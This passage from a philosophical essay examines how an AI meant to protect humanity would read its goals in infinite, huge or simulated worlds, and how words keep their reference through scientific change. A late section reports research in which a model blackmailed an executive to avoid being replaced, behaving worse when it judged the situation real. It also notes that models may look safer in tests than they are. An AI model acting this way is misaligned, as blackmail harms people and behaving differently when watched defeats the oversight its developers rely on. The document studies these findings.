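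One could adopt a weaker kind of impartiality, on which swapping two people's positions makes no difference. In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function satisfies both this condition and the Pareto principle across all infinite rows of people.

- List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign one to each person in the row.
- For any number r between 0 and 1, let W(r) be the universe in which exactly the people with fractions below r are alive. Let W⁺(r) be the same universe with one extra survivor, which makes it better.
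- If s is even slightly larger than r, then W(s) has infinitely many survivors who are dead in W(r). After a swap of two people if necessary, it is better than W⁺(r).
- A utility function must therefore leave a gap between its values for W(r) and W⁺(r), and the gaps for different values of r can't overlap.
- Every gap contains a fraction, so there can be no more gaps than fractions. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

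This theorem is one reason it would be hard to extend de Blanc's translation method beyond finite models. A guardian could use a ranking without numbers, and complete rankings that satisfy both conditions do exist mathematically. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so programmers couldn't give one to a machine.

Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), does not require every pair of universes to be comparable. She assumes the Pareto principle, transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that it is possible to rearrange who occupies which position. She also assumes that if one universe is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair with exactly the same pattern. It follows that a vast number of pairs of infinite universes are incomparable, meaning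 that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The table shows how this happens in a small example, where each group contains infinitely many people.

| Group | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live | Live |
| 2 | Live | Die |
| 3 | Die | Live |
| 4 | Die | Die |

Swapping groups 2 and 3 turns each policy into the other, so neither can be better. They cannot be equally good either. If they were, a version of policy B that also saved one person from group 2 would be exactly as good as policy A too, because each group would still contain infinitely many people and the comparison would have the same pattern as before. The two versions of policy B would then be equally good, even though one saves an extra life.

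This example requires infinite groups. If two policies affect only finitely many people differently, a guardian can add up the differences without contradicting any of Askell's assumptions. Incomparability would become a practical problem if the guardian chose on behalf of all its duplicates, or if it found a way to influence an infinite future.

### Universes that are huge but finite

A finite total always falls when something of value disappears, so there is no paralysis in a finite universe of any size. On the total view, losing the Earth is just as bad with a trillion other inhabited planets as with none. But a guardian's goal could still be badly worded for a very large universe. If it defined a catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of all the value in the universe, the end of humanity would no longer count as one. Greaves avoids this by measuring the loss against humanity's own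 prospects.

Some theories value a universe by something other than a sum. Average utilitarianism uses the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) considers 10 billion people at welfare level 1, and a choice between raising them all to level 2 and creating new people at level 1.5. On the total view, creating enough new people is better. On the average view, improving the existing lives is always better, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. The survival of a huge future population therefore seems much less important on the average view than on the total view.

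Tarsney and Thomas show that the comparison changes when there is a large background population, meaning people or animals the choice doesn't affect, such as distant aliens or creatures that died long ago. The table gives the average welfare for each option, with 10¹² new people and a background of 10¹⁵ lives at level 1.

| Option | No background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 1 | 1 |
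| Raise the existing people to level 2 | 2 | 1.00001 |
| Create 10¹² people at level 1.5 | 1.495 | 1.0005 |

With the background, creating people is about fifty times as great an improvement as raising the existing ones. To see why, let the background contain N lives with average welfare b, and let an option lead to n other lives with total welfare T. The overall average is

b + (T − nb) / (N + n).

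If N is enormous, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on T − nb. This is the formula for critical-level utilitarianism, on which each life counts for the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed level, with the background average b as that level. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other theories. Variable value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows, also come to resemble critical-level views, because one more person hardly changes the size of an already enormous population.

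These views become sensitive to scale, like the total view, but they match it exactly only if the background average is zero. Learning more about the background can therefore reverse a judgement about extinction. If future human lives would have an average welfare of 2 and the background average is 1, their existence makes the universe better. If the guardian then discovers that aliens are everywhere and have an average welfare of 3, the same human lives lower the average, and painless extinction would be better than survival. If the background is instead mostly miserable animals, even human lives slightly worse than nothing would raise the average and count in favour of survival.

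Many people find it absurd that the welfare of distant aliens should affect whether to save humanity. Derek Parfit similarly objected to average views on the grounds that research into the lives of ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Leaving the background out of the calculation would avoid this problem, but Tarsney and Thomas argue against it. They also suggest that agents with these views may be open to a new form of manipulation. For example, someone might breed an enormous number of contented insects to influence an averaging guardian.

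The background has to be larger when more lives are at stake. At any time in recent history, the Earth has had billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. Tarsney and Thomas conclude that the real background is at least much larger than the present human population, and large enough to make averagists care considerably more about existential catastrophe. But Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. Suppose the background is 10²⁰ lives at level 1. A future of 10²⁰ lives at level 2 raises the average by 0.5, and one of 10³² lives at level 2 raises it by almost 1, so a future with a trillion times as many people is worth only about twice as much. An averaging guardian would therefore behave like a critical-level one until the future population reached roughly the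 size of the background, and would give little weight to growth beyond that.

### Whether duplicates add value

All these sums assume that identical lives count separately. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, and so would not be wrong for that reason. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state already exists somewhere, so Unification would also imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are.

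Bostrom also argues against Unification from how we use evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic microwave background at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big world, some observers see a reading of 3.1 because of a freak error. Under Duplication, observers who see 2.7 are vastly more common if 2.7 is the true value, so seeing it is good evidence. Under Unification, each possible experience exists exactly once whatever the true temperature is, so the reading is no evidence. Bostrom adds that Unification would have an odd consequence: your brain could begin to produce experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state that a brain in another galaxy had already been in.

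On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) dismissed the ethical argument as wishful thinking. He said ethics can survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. The charge of wishful thinking has some force, since an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. But it is hard to see how one history could be rarer than another unless identical experiences count more than once, as Duplication implies.

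A better argument for Unification considers how one mind could become two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone splits every wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, then pulls the halves apart to make two computers. He argues that the second stream of experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half can then compute independently of the other. If the mind was in pain, this means that inserting the insulation doubled the amount of pain, even though the same signals flow along the same paths as before and the mind notices nothing. Bostrom concludes that if the insulation leaks at random, there can even be a fractional number of identical experiences.

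Engineers sometimes run the same program on several computers and compare the results, in case one fails. Under Duplication, a guardian that did this for digital people would multiply everything they felt. Switching off a faulty machine would then end one of several streams of experience, though none of the digital people would notice or lose any memories. A supporter of Unification can say, as most engineers would, that nothing bad has happened.

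One can also accept Duplication but doubt that a second identical life is worth as much as the first. Someone who values variety might think it adds nothing new, like a second copy of a book. This view is reasonable for happy lives, and it could stop a guardian from filling the galaxy with copies of one blissful experience. It is much less attractive for unhappy lives, because a second person in agony needs help as much as the first.

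### Whether a copy elsewhere makes a death less bad

Parfit thought that dying while a replica carries on is about as good as ordinary survival. If so, and if it doesn't matter what causes a replica to exist, a distant twin with your memories and plans should do as well as Parfit's replica on Mars. Distant copies might also remove some of what makes extinction especially bad. Many people think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths because it would also destroy every language, piece of music and unfinished project. In a big world, all of these exist infinitely many times over, so extinction here would still kill eight billion people but wouldn't destroy the only copy of anything.

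The opposing argument is that a death here is still a loss, because a distant twin can't replace the woman who dies for anyone here. Parfit's replica on Mars can look after his family and finish his book, but a twin 10^(10²⁹) metres away has her own family, and the children on this planet still lose their mother. The twin would also have existed whether or not the death happened, so she doesn't compensate for it. On the counterfactual account of harm, the woman who dies is worse off than she would have been, and the twin's existence doesn't change that. Bostrom makes a similar point about torture, which seems no less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere.

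This second case seems stronger for individual deaths. The first has some force for people who value what is unique about humanity. But they might care only whether it is unique in the part of the universe that anyone here could ever reach.

A guardian that relied on copies would also have to consider what happens to them. Tegmark's nearest duplicate of everything within 100 light-years of us has the same asteroids in the same positions, and he expects its inhabitants to perceive exactly what we perceive for the next century. If an asteroid is going to hit the Earth next year, the duplicate Earth will be hit too.

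## Protecting humanity in a world that may be simulated

According to the simulation hypothesis, our world is a computation run by beings outside it. If an AI built to protect humanity came to believe this, it would have to decide whether the people around it were still the people its makers wanted it to protect. It would also have to consider the new danger that those beings could stop the computation.

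### Bostrom's argument

The best-known case for the hypothesis is Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. He argues that "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that physics allows, could run ancestor simulations that reproduce the mental lives of everyone in their past or in some variation on it. He estimates that one such simulation would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the simulation using at most about a millionth of its capacity for one second.

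Simulating brains takes most of this computing. The simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, simulate distant stars roughly, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

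f_sim = f_p f_I N_I / (f_p f_I N_I + 1).

The 1 stands for each civilisation's original history, and the formula assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as an original one. Suppose 1% of civilisations run 1,000 simulations each. There are 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 original ones, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. If the civilisations that ran simulations ran a billion each, f_sim would stay below 1% only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 billion ran any.

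Because N_I could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

To get from the third of these to a belief about yourself, you need what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. Without a test, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though you differ from other people in many ways. Likewise, if 91% of people like you live in simulations and you can't tell which group you are in, you should be 91% confident that you live in one.

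Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which makes the chance that we live in a simulation about a third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes a later figure of around 20% to him.

A guardian's success could make the simulation hypothesis more credible. If it brought humanity safely to a posthuman stage, that would count against the first possibility, and if people then started running ancestor simulations, that would count against the second. Bostrom thinks those people would have to conclude that they were simulated too. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a new argument that we are probably simulated, but he denies that running many simulations ourselves must make this more likely.

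### Objections to the argument

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that calling a machine a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. One objection is that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, so perhaps a simulated brain doesn't feel anything. The paper accepts part of this objection, agreeing that a film of a brain isn't conscious and that neither is a table of entries that an observer chooses to interpret as a mind. But it distinguishes these from a machine that physically has the causal organisation behind consciousness.

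*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) raises another worry about consciousness. If experience takes a lot of computing and has no practical use, simulators might leave it out of most of the people they create. Anyone who has experiences would then have some evidence that they live outside a simulation.

The argument can also seem to undermine its own evidence. We expect future computers to be powerful because of what we have learned about physics and engineering in this world, but if this world is a simulation, that knowledge may not apply outside it. Turchin and colleagues reply that the simulators needn't be our descendants or live under our physics, as long as someone has abundant computing power. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, but it also makes the simulators' motives harder to guess. A guardian would need to guess those motives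 to judge how long the simulators will keep the simulation running.

It is also unclear how to count simulated minds. One could split a computer running a mind into two thinner machines that each run the same mind, as in Bostrom's example of a computer made of copper wires. Turchin and colleagues suggest weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses, so that splitting a machine doesn't change the total weight. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. If a simulated mind used a millionth of the energy of a biological brain, but there were a billion simulated minds for every biological one, the simulated minds would still outweigh the biological ones by 1,000 to 1.

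### Whether physics allows it

Physicists writing in 2025 disagreed about whether our world could be a simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated the energy and power needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. Every version required an impossible or astronomically large amount. He concluded that a universe with the same physics as ours could not simulate ours.

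In their commentary *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) call Vazza's paper technically impressive but say it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom considered it infeasible to simulate the universe down to the quantum level without new physics. He expected simulators to compute only what was needed to stop people from noticing anything odd. He also allowed for simulators whose physics differs from ours, a possibility Vazza doesn't rule out.

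*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that our universe cannot be a simulation of any kind. The argument has roughly these steps.

1. A purely computational theory of everything would be a set of axioms from which a mechanical procedure derives the facts.
2. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this sort that can express arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.
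3. Some of those truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So there are physical facts that no algorithm can reach.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so our universe isn't one.

The argument by Faizal and colleagues is weak because it infers limits on what an algorithm can produce from limits on what it can prove. An ordinary laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, even though no program can determine in every case whether one pattern will ever turn into another. A simulator would have to calculate what happens next, but it wouldn't have to prove every truth about the result. Faizal and colleagues also rely on a disputed argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding can grasp truths that no computer can.

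Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, which Faizal and colleagues reject. The thesis is, roughly, that a computer could reproduce any physical process. Using a theorem about programs that have access to their own code, he proves that we might be in a simulation, and even in one that we are running ourselves. His proof shows that the idea is coherent if the thesis is true, but not how likely the idea is.

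Observations might help show whether our world is simulated. A team led by the physicist Martin Savage suggested in 2012 that if simulators had built space as a grid, as physicists do in their own simulations, the grid might affect the highest-energy cosmic rays. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists rounding errors in the laws of physics as another possible sign. Turchin and colleagues describe an experiment on random errors in computer memory. If radiation in the simulators' world caused these errors, they should be equally common wherever in our world the computer was. The errors became much rarer in an underground bunker, so their cause lies in our world.

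*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) points out that an anomaly could show that we are simulated, but no observation could show that we aren't, because the simulators could have programmed whatever we observe. When news reports said physicists had disproved the simulation hypothesis, the computer scientist Aaronson replied in *Because you asked* that it was unfalsifiable. An AI guardian would therefore have to rely mostly on philosophical arguments, and might change its mind about whether we are simulated without observing anything new.

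### Chalmers on simulated worlds

Chalmers thinks that a simulated world is a real world made of computation. If we learned that outsiders had created our universe and that bits underlie its particles, he argues, we would have discovered what hands and trees are made of, and "I have hands" would still be true. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects Bostrom's argument because he thinks it requires an unjustified doubt about whether we have real human hands. Greene uses Chalmers's view to reply that we have them whether or not the world is simulated.

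If Chalmers is right, discovering that the world is simulated would be a reduction, like discovering that heat is molecular motion. People would turn out to consist of bits, but they would still be real, and a guardian could go on valuing them. Simulated fires would still hurt and kill simulated people. The guardian should also keep deflecting asteroids, since a simulated asteroid would kill everyone just as surely.

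A critic might object that a simulated flood contains no water, because anyone outside would find the computer dry. Chalmers can agree that the flood contains nothing the outsiders call water and still say that it contains what the inhabitants have always called water. The guardian's duties shouldn't depend on this argument about words, because if simulated people can suffer, an outsider has a reason to help them even if he refuses to call them human.

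A more serious problem is that a simulation might leave out some of the things its inhabitants believe in. Bostrom considers selective simulations, which contain only one person or a small group in full detail. Everyone else would be a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough to seem normal. If shadow-people had no experiences, many apparent deaths would not be the deaths of conscious people, even though Chalmers was right about hands and trees.

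Simulators could also skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time, so a famine in the history books might never have hurt anyone. Bostrom thinks it's reasonable for people to believe they live in a single-person simulation only if such simulations are vastly more common than complete ancestor simulations. There would have to be about 100 billion single-person simulations for every ancestor simulation before most simulated people lived in the single-person kind.

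If the objection that computers can't be conscious is correct, anyone who has experiences can conclude that they aren't purely computational. They would then have a reason to reject the simulation hypothesis about themselves, and their own death would be no less real. But a guardian can't observe other people's experiences. If it became convinced that the world was simulated and that computation never produces experience, it would have to conclude that nobody around it could feel anything. Ideally it would notice that people's reports of their experiences are evidence against that combination of beliefs, but it might instead decide that the reports were part of the program.

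### Shutdown

Even if Chalmers is right and the guardian's goal stays the same, the list of dangers changes. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists possible causes of sudden human extinction in rough order of probability. It ranks the shutdown of our simulation third, below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology but above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered diseases. Bostrom meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion, but he thought it would be intellectually dishonest to leave shutdown out before somebody had refuted the simulation argument.

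The simulators might end our simulation for reasons of their own or because of something we do. An obvious trigger would be running ancestor simulations ourselves, because any computer inside a simulation ultimately runs on the computer outside. If every simulated civilisation ran millions of simulations, whose inhabitants did the same, the outside computer could never run them all. Greene notes that programmers today usually terminate a runaway program. The simulators could instead modify our world, for example by changing its physics so that computers powerful enough to run ancestor simulations failed. But that would spoil their results if they were running many versions of history to find out what caused the First World War.

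In Greene's main example, a computer scientist named Margaret has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original Margaret and −1 if she is simulated, because the program would then kill her. Not running it is worth 0.

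Suppose the program creates a million simulated Margarets who reason just as the original does. If Margaret decides to run it, so will nearly all the others, and the chance that she is the original is about one in a million. By this reasoning, running the program has an expected value of almost −1, so she shouldn't do it. The case is less clear for decision theorists who count only what an act causes. They would have her run the program if she thinks the chance that it would kill her is below one half. But the more she leans towards running it, the more likely it seems that she is simulated, and the more she leans against it, the safer running it seems. On some versions of the theory, she therefore never settles on a decision.

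If Margaret decides not to run the program for reasons that the original Margaret would share, she also has reason to think that nobody ever ran it and that she isn't simulated. Greene thinks the same may hold for humanity. We should not run ancestor simulations, and if we expect civilisations like ours not to run them either, we should believe that we aren't in one.

Greene also questions experiments that test whether we live in a simulation. He compares them to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We learn very little when nothing strange happens, which is the usual result. If an experiment did show that our world is simulated, the discovery might ruin the simulation for historical research and lead the operators to end it.

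In a simplified version of his calculation, let K be the value of learning that we are simulated, L the loss if the operators end our world, and q the chance that they do so once we find out. If the usual result is worth nothing, the experiment is worth doing only if

(1 − q)K > qL.

The probability that we live in a simulation doesn't affect this calculation, because without a discovery there is nothing to gain or lose. If q is 1%, the experiment is worthwhile only if the end of the world is less than 99 times as bad as the knowledge is good. Greene points out that nobody would have accepted a 1% risk, or even a 0.001% risk, of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the world unless the benefits were extreme.

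The calculation assumes that not experimenting is safe, but the simulation's operators might get bored with a world that never investigates itself and shut it down. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that we should try to lead interesting lives so that whoever is running the simulation wants to continue it. Greene admits that some simulators might be studying how people react when they find out they are simulated. The calculation should therefore depend on how much an experiment changes the chance of shutdown, and we don't know whether it would raise or lower that chance. Greene thinks current practice in computing and research gives some reason to expect termination. That seems fair if the simulators are our descendants, but current practice is much weaker evidence about what aliens would do.

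Switching on a guardian might itself bring about the shutdown it was supposed to prevent. Turchin and colleagues think that simulations of the creation of the first artificial general intelligence should be among the most common kinds, and that the operators would end most simulations once they had modelled that event. The guardian might also ban detailed simulations as a precaution, but this could have drawbacks. In a report for the Sentience Institute, the philosopher Bradford Saad expects simulation technology to offer ways of reducing catastrophic risks as well as creating them.

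### A shorter future

Many people consider extinction especially bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik argues that simulations make those lives count for less in our decisions. Simulators can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one, so if we have simulated copies, most of them probably have no long future. But when we help people or animals now, every copy of us does the same.

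Tomasik compares the value of trying to improve the far future with the value of helping now. Leaving out some detail, his ratio is

T × D / (E/N + F).

| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience than a present one | 10⁴ |
| D | Discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future | 10⁻³ |
| E/N | Near-term experience on Earth, divided by all the experience an average spacefaring civilisation will produce | 10⁻³⁰ |
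| F | Share of that future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space | 10⁻⁶ |

Without simulations, F is zero and the far future is 10³¹ times as important as the present. With Tomasik's guess for F, it is still about 10⁷ times as important, but assuming a larger far future would not increase that ratio much, because E/N is already negligible compared with F.

The estimate of F is little more than a guess, and if F were 10⁻²⁰, the ratio would rise to 10²¹. But Tomasik's argument doesn't require confidence in the simulation hypothesis. If you gave only a 1% chance to simulations being as common as he supposes, the ratio would rise from about 10⁷ to about 10⁹, still far below 10³¹. This is because he thinks of himself as deciding for all his copies, so even a small chance that there are astronomically many of them greatly affects the result. Someone who cares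 only about what their own act causes could reject this step, but Tomasik gets the same ratio by assuming that he is a random one of the people who think they live on Earth before space colonisation.

Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering and would probably prefer that nobody colonised space. He acknowledges that people who want to prevent extinction may not need to discount the future as much as he does, because survival doesn't depend on later generations keeping our values.

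A shorter future could also change which events count as existential catastrophes. Suppose a plague would kill 60% of humanity, and the population would take two centuries to recover. If humanity has millions of years ahead of it, the plague destroys a tiny fraction of the expected value of the future. If the operators will end the simulation in fifty years, the plague destroys roughly 60% of the remaining value, because the population won't have time to recover. Under Greaves's definition, with the threshold at 50%, the guardian would have to reclassify the plague as an existential catastrophe, although it would kill the same people.

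### The operators

If we live in a simulation, humanity's safety depends on the people or machines who run it. Bostrom compares them to gods because they would have created our world, and could see everything in it and break its physical laws. They might also reward or punish our behaviour, and they couldn't be sure that they weren't simulated themselves. An AI protecting humanity might therefore try to please them, bargain with them or hide its plans from them, though it would have very little idea of what they want.

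The operators' power also matters for definitions of survival that include autonomy, such as the one Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use. If autonomy requires that nobody outside could override our decisions, humanity in a simulation has never had it, and a guardian might conclude that the catastrophe happened at the beginning of history. A more sensible test is whether outsiders actually interfere, since people who live below a dam are free even though its engineers could flood their valley.

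The operators could also save people. Greene mentions that they might move everyone to a paradise when our simulation ends, perhaps because they felt morally obliged to. He compares relying on this to "speculative theology", since nobody can predict the moral beliefs of posthumans. A guardian that relied on it might do less to keep people alive here.

### Pausing, copying and restoring

Suppose the operators pause our world for a thousand years of their time and then resume it. Nobody inside would notice, because the next moment of our time follows directly from the last. On the comparative account of harm, the pause harms no one, since everybody's life goes as it would have without it. If the operators never resume it, everyone loses the rest of their lives. The two cases are identical at the moment of the pause, as with the archive of brain scans, so whether the operators have harmed anyone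 depends on what they do afterwards.

The theory of algorithmic idealism identifies a person with an informational "self state" that doesn't need a material object to realise it (*Algorithmic Idealism*, 2024). According to *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller concludes from such a theory that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' existence from their own point of view. The paper calls this prediction counterintuitive and notes that it depends on the theory. An AI guardian that accepted this prediction might no longer count shutdown as a catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that it would still count ordinary death as one.

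Copying our world takes nothing away from the people in the original. But if identical experiences count separately, as Bostrom argues, running the copy would double the total suffering and happiness.

It is harder to say whether restoring a world from a saved state harms anyone. Suppose the operators save our world on Monday, an asteroid kills everyone on Thursday, and the operators restore Monday's version on Friday. On the pattern view, everyone has survived but lost three days, much as Parfit's replica lacks the last few days of the man on Earth. An animalist could say that everyone died on Thursday and the operators then made replacements. Learning that the world is simulated therefore doesn't settle the dispute about what a person is.

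Now suppose there is no asteroid and the operators go back a year. The about 130 million babies born in that year would all disappear. If events then went slightly differently, other children would be born in their place. About 60 million people who had died would be alive again, and everyone else would lose a year of memories. The comparative account implies that the babies would suffer an enormous loss, since they would otherwise have gone on living. So a guardian would be wrong to treat saved states as a harmless way to undo a catastrophe, even if it knew that the operators kept them.

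### Treating real people as unreal

A guardian could also make the opposite mistake and care less about harm because it thought its surroundings weren't real. This is a more immediate problem than shutdown, because developers already test AI systems in artificial settings. The emails, bank accounts and people in these tests are often invented, and damaging them hurts nobody. This is true even on Chalmers's view, since a fictional employee may be just a few lines of text, with nothing like the workings of a mind.

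Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

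Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) examined how such beliefs relate to behaviour. In a fictional office, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model cared less about harm it thought was simulated. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it suggests that a model that recognises tests may look safer in them than it is.

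An AI that went through many tests might reason about them as Bostrom reasons about simulations. If it faces 1,000 tests for every real situation and can't tell them apart, it should be about 99.9% confident that it is in a test. It still shouldn't ignore the remaining 0.1%, because an action that would kill all eight billion people in a real situation would cause about eight million deaths in expectation. The action would be reasonable only if the AI gave no weight to the possibility that the people were real, or if it gained something enormous from succeeding in tests.

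Designers might try to make tests indistinguishable from reality, so that an AI would have to behave well in both. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that cannot tell whether they are simulated, and considers two objections. An agent might know that it is conscious and believe that no simulated agent could be. Or a sufficiently capable agent might always be able to expose the simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. The second objection would be especially serious for a superintelligent guardian. It might know that the people in its tests were fictional, and its makers would then learn little about how it would treat real people.

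## Whether words keep their reference through scientific revolutions

Nobody has yet had to decide what "death" and "humanity" cover in a simulated or infinite world. But scientists have abandoned many theories since the seventeenth century and continued to use only some of their words. Philosophers of science have argued for more than sixty years about whether those words kept their reference, which is the thing or kind of thing a word picks out.

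### Descriptions and causes

On the descriptive view, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. For a scientific term, the description comes from the surrounding theory, so "electron" refers to whatever behaves roughly as physicists believe electrons do.

Saul Kripke attacked this view in lectures in 1970. Many people know nothing about Kurt Gödel except that he proved a famous theorem about arithmetic. Kripke asked his audience to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt had proved it and that Gödel had taken the credit. On the descriptive view, these people would have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". It seems more natural to say that they were talking about Gödel and were wrong about what he did.

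On the causal view, which Kripke proposed instead, someone first gives a thing a name, and others learn the name from earlier speakers. The name keeps referring to that thing even if most of what people later believe about it is false. Hilary Putnam applied the idea to kinds of stuff in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, shortened to XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have described water as the clear liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst. XYZ fits that description, so on the descriptive view our word covered it. On the causal view, "water" on Earth referred only to the kind of liquid in our own lakes. A traveller who called XYZ water would have been making a mistake that chemists could later correct.

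Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects that no such liquid could exist, because no other combination of the known elements could share all of water's measurable properties. But in some real cases, the samples people applied a word to have turned out to be of two kinds. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour found that the stones people called jade were two minerals, now called nephrite and jadeite. The causal view doesn't determine which of them "jade" had referred to. Jewellers went on using the word for both, though they could have kept it for one.

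Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning materials supposedly give off. Nothing fits that description, so on the descriptive view the word refers to nothing, as most people now think. On the causal view, if the word named whatever is responsible for burning, it referred to oxygen, which burning materials take in. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* reports the complaint that the causal theory makes reference too easy, while descriptive theories can't explain how words keep referring when theories change. Hao defends a hybrid theory, in which a term refers through a description of what its referent causes under particular experimental conditions.

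Whether a term refers to anything may even vary between one person's uses of it. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, gave the name "dephlogisticated air" to a gas in which candles burned unusually well. As a description, the name fits nothing, since there was no phlogiston to remove. But when Priestley reported feeling light and easy after breathing the gas, he was talking about oxygen, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out.

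Samples alone never quite fix what a general word refers to. Norton repeats the standard difficulty that somebody who points at a furry animal and says "cat" could be naming cats, furry things, four-legged things or living things. Adding a description usually helps, but Brigandt (2005) argues in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* that samples and descriptions together still don't explain the reference of some scientific terms. His example is "homology", which biologists use for the same organ in different species, such as a bat's wing and a human arm.

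### Newton's "mass"

Isaac Newton defined mass as the quantity of matter in a body. In his physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's special relativity, no single quantity meets both conditions. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the mass a body has for an observer moving along with it, and all observers agree on its value. Relativistic mass is rest mass multiplied by

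γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 4 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light.

Course notes from the University of Illinois give a reason for using the second quantity. Suppose two observers, one moving fast, watch a collision push a disk slightly sideways. They agree about the sideways distance but disagree by a factor of γ about how long the movement took, and therefore about the sideways velocity. If momentum is mass times velocity, and both are to find that collisions leave total momentum unchanged, the observer who sees the disk rushing past has to assign it γ times as much mass.

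In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" had referred to relativistic mass or rest mass.

1. Two claims are central to Newton's use of "mass": that momentum is mass times velocity, and that a body's mass is the same for every observer.
2. If the word referred to relativistic mass, the first claim is true and the second false. If it referred to rest mass, the second is true and the first false.
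3. Nothing that Newton or his followers said or did favours either quantity. They relied on both claims without knowing that these could conflict. The bodies they studied moved so slowly that the two quantities were practically equal, so every measurement of one was also a measurement of the other.
4. The word didn't refer to nothing, because Newtonians used it to say many true things, such as that the Sun has more mass than the Moon.
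5. There is therefore no fact about which of the two the word referred to.

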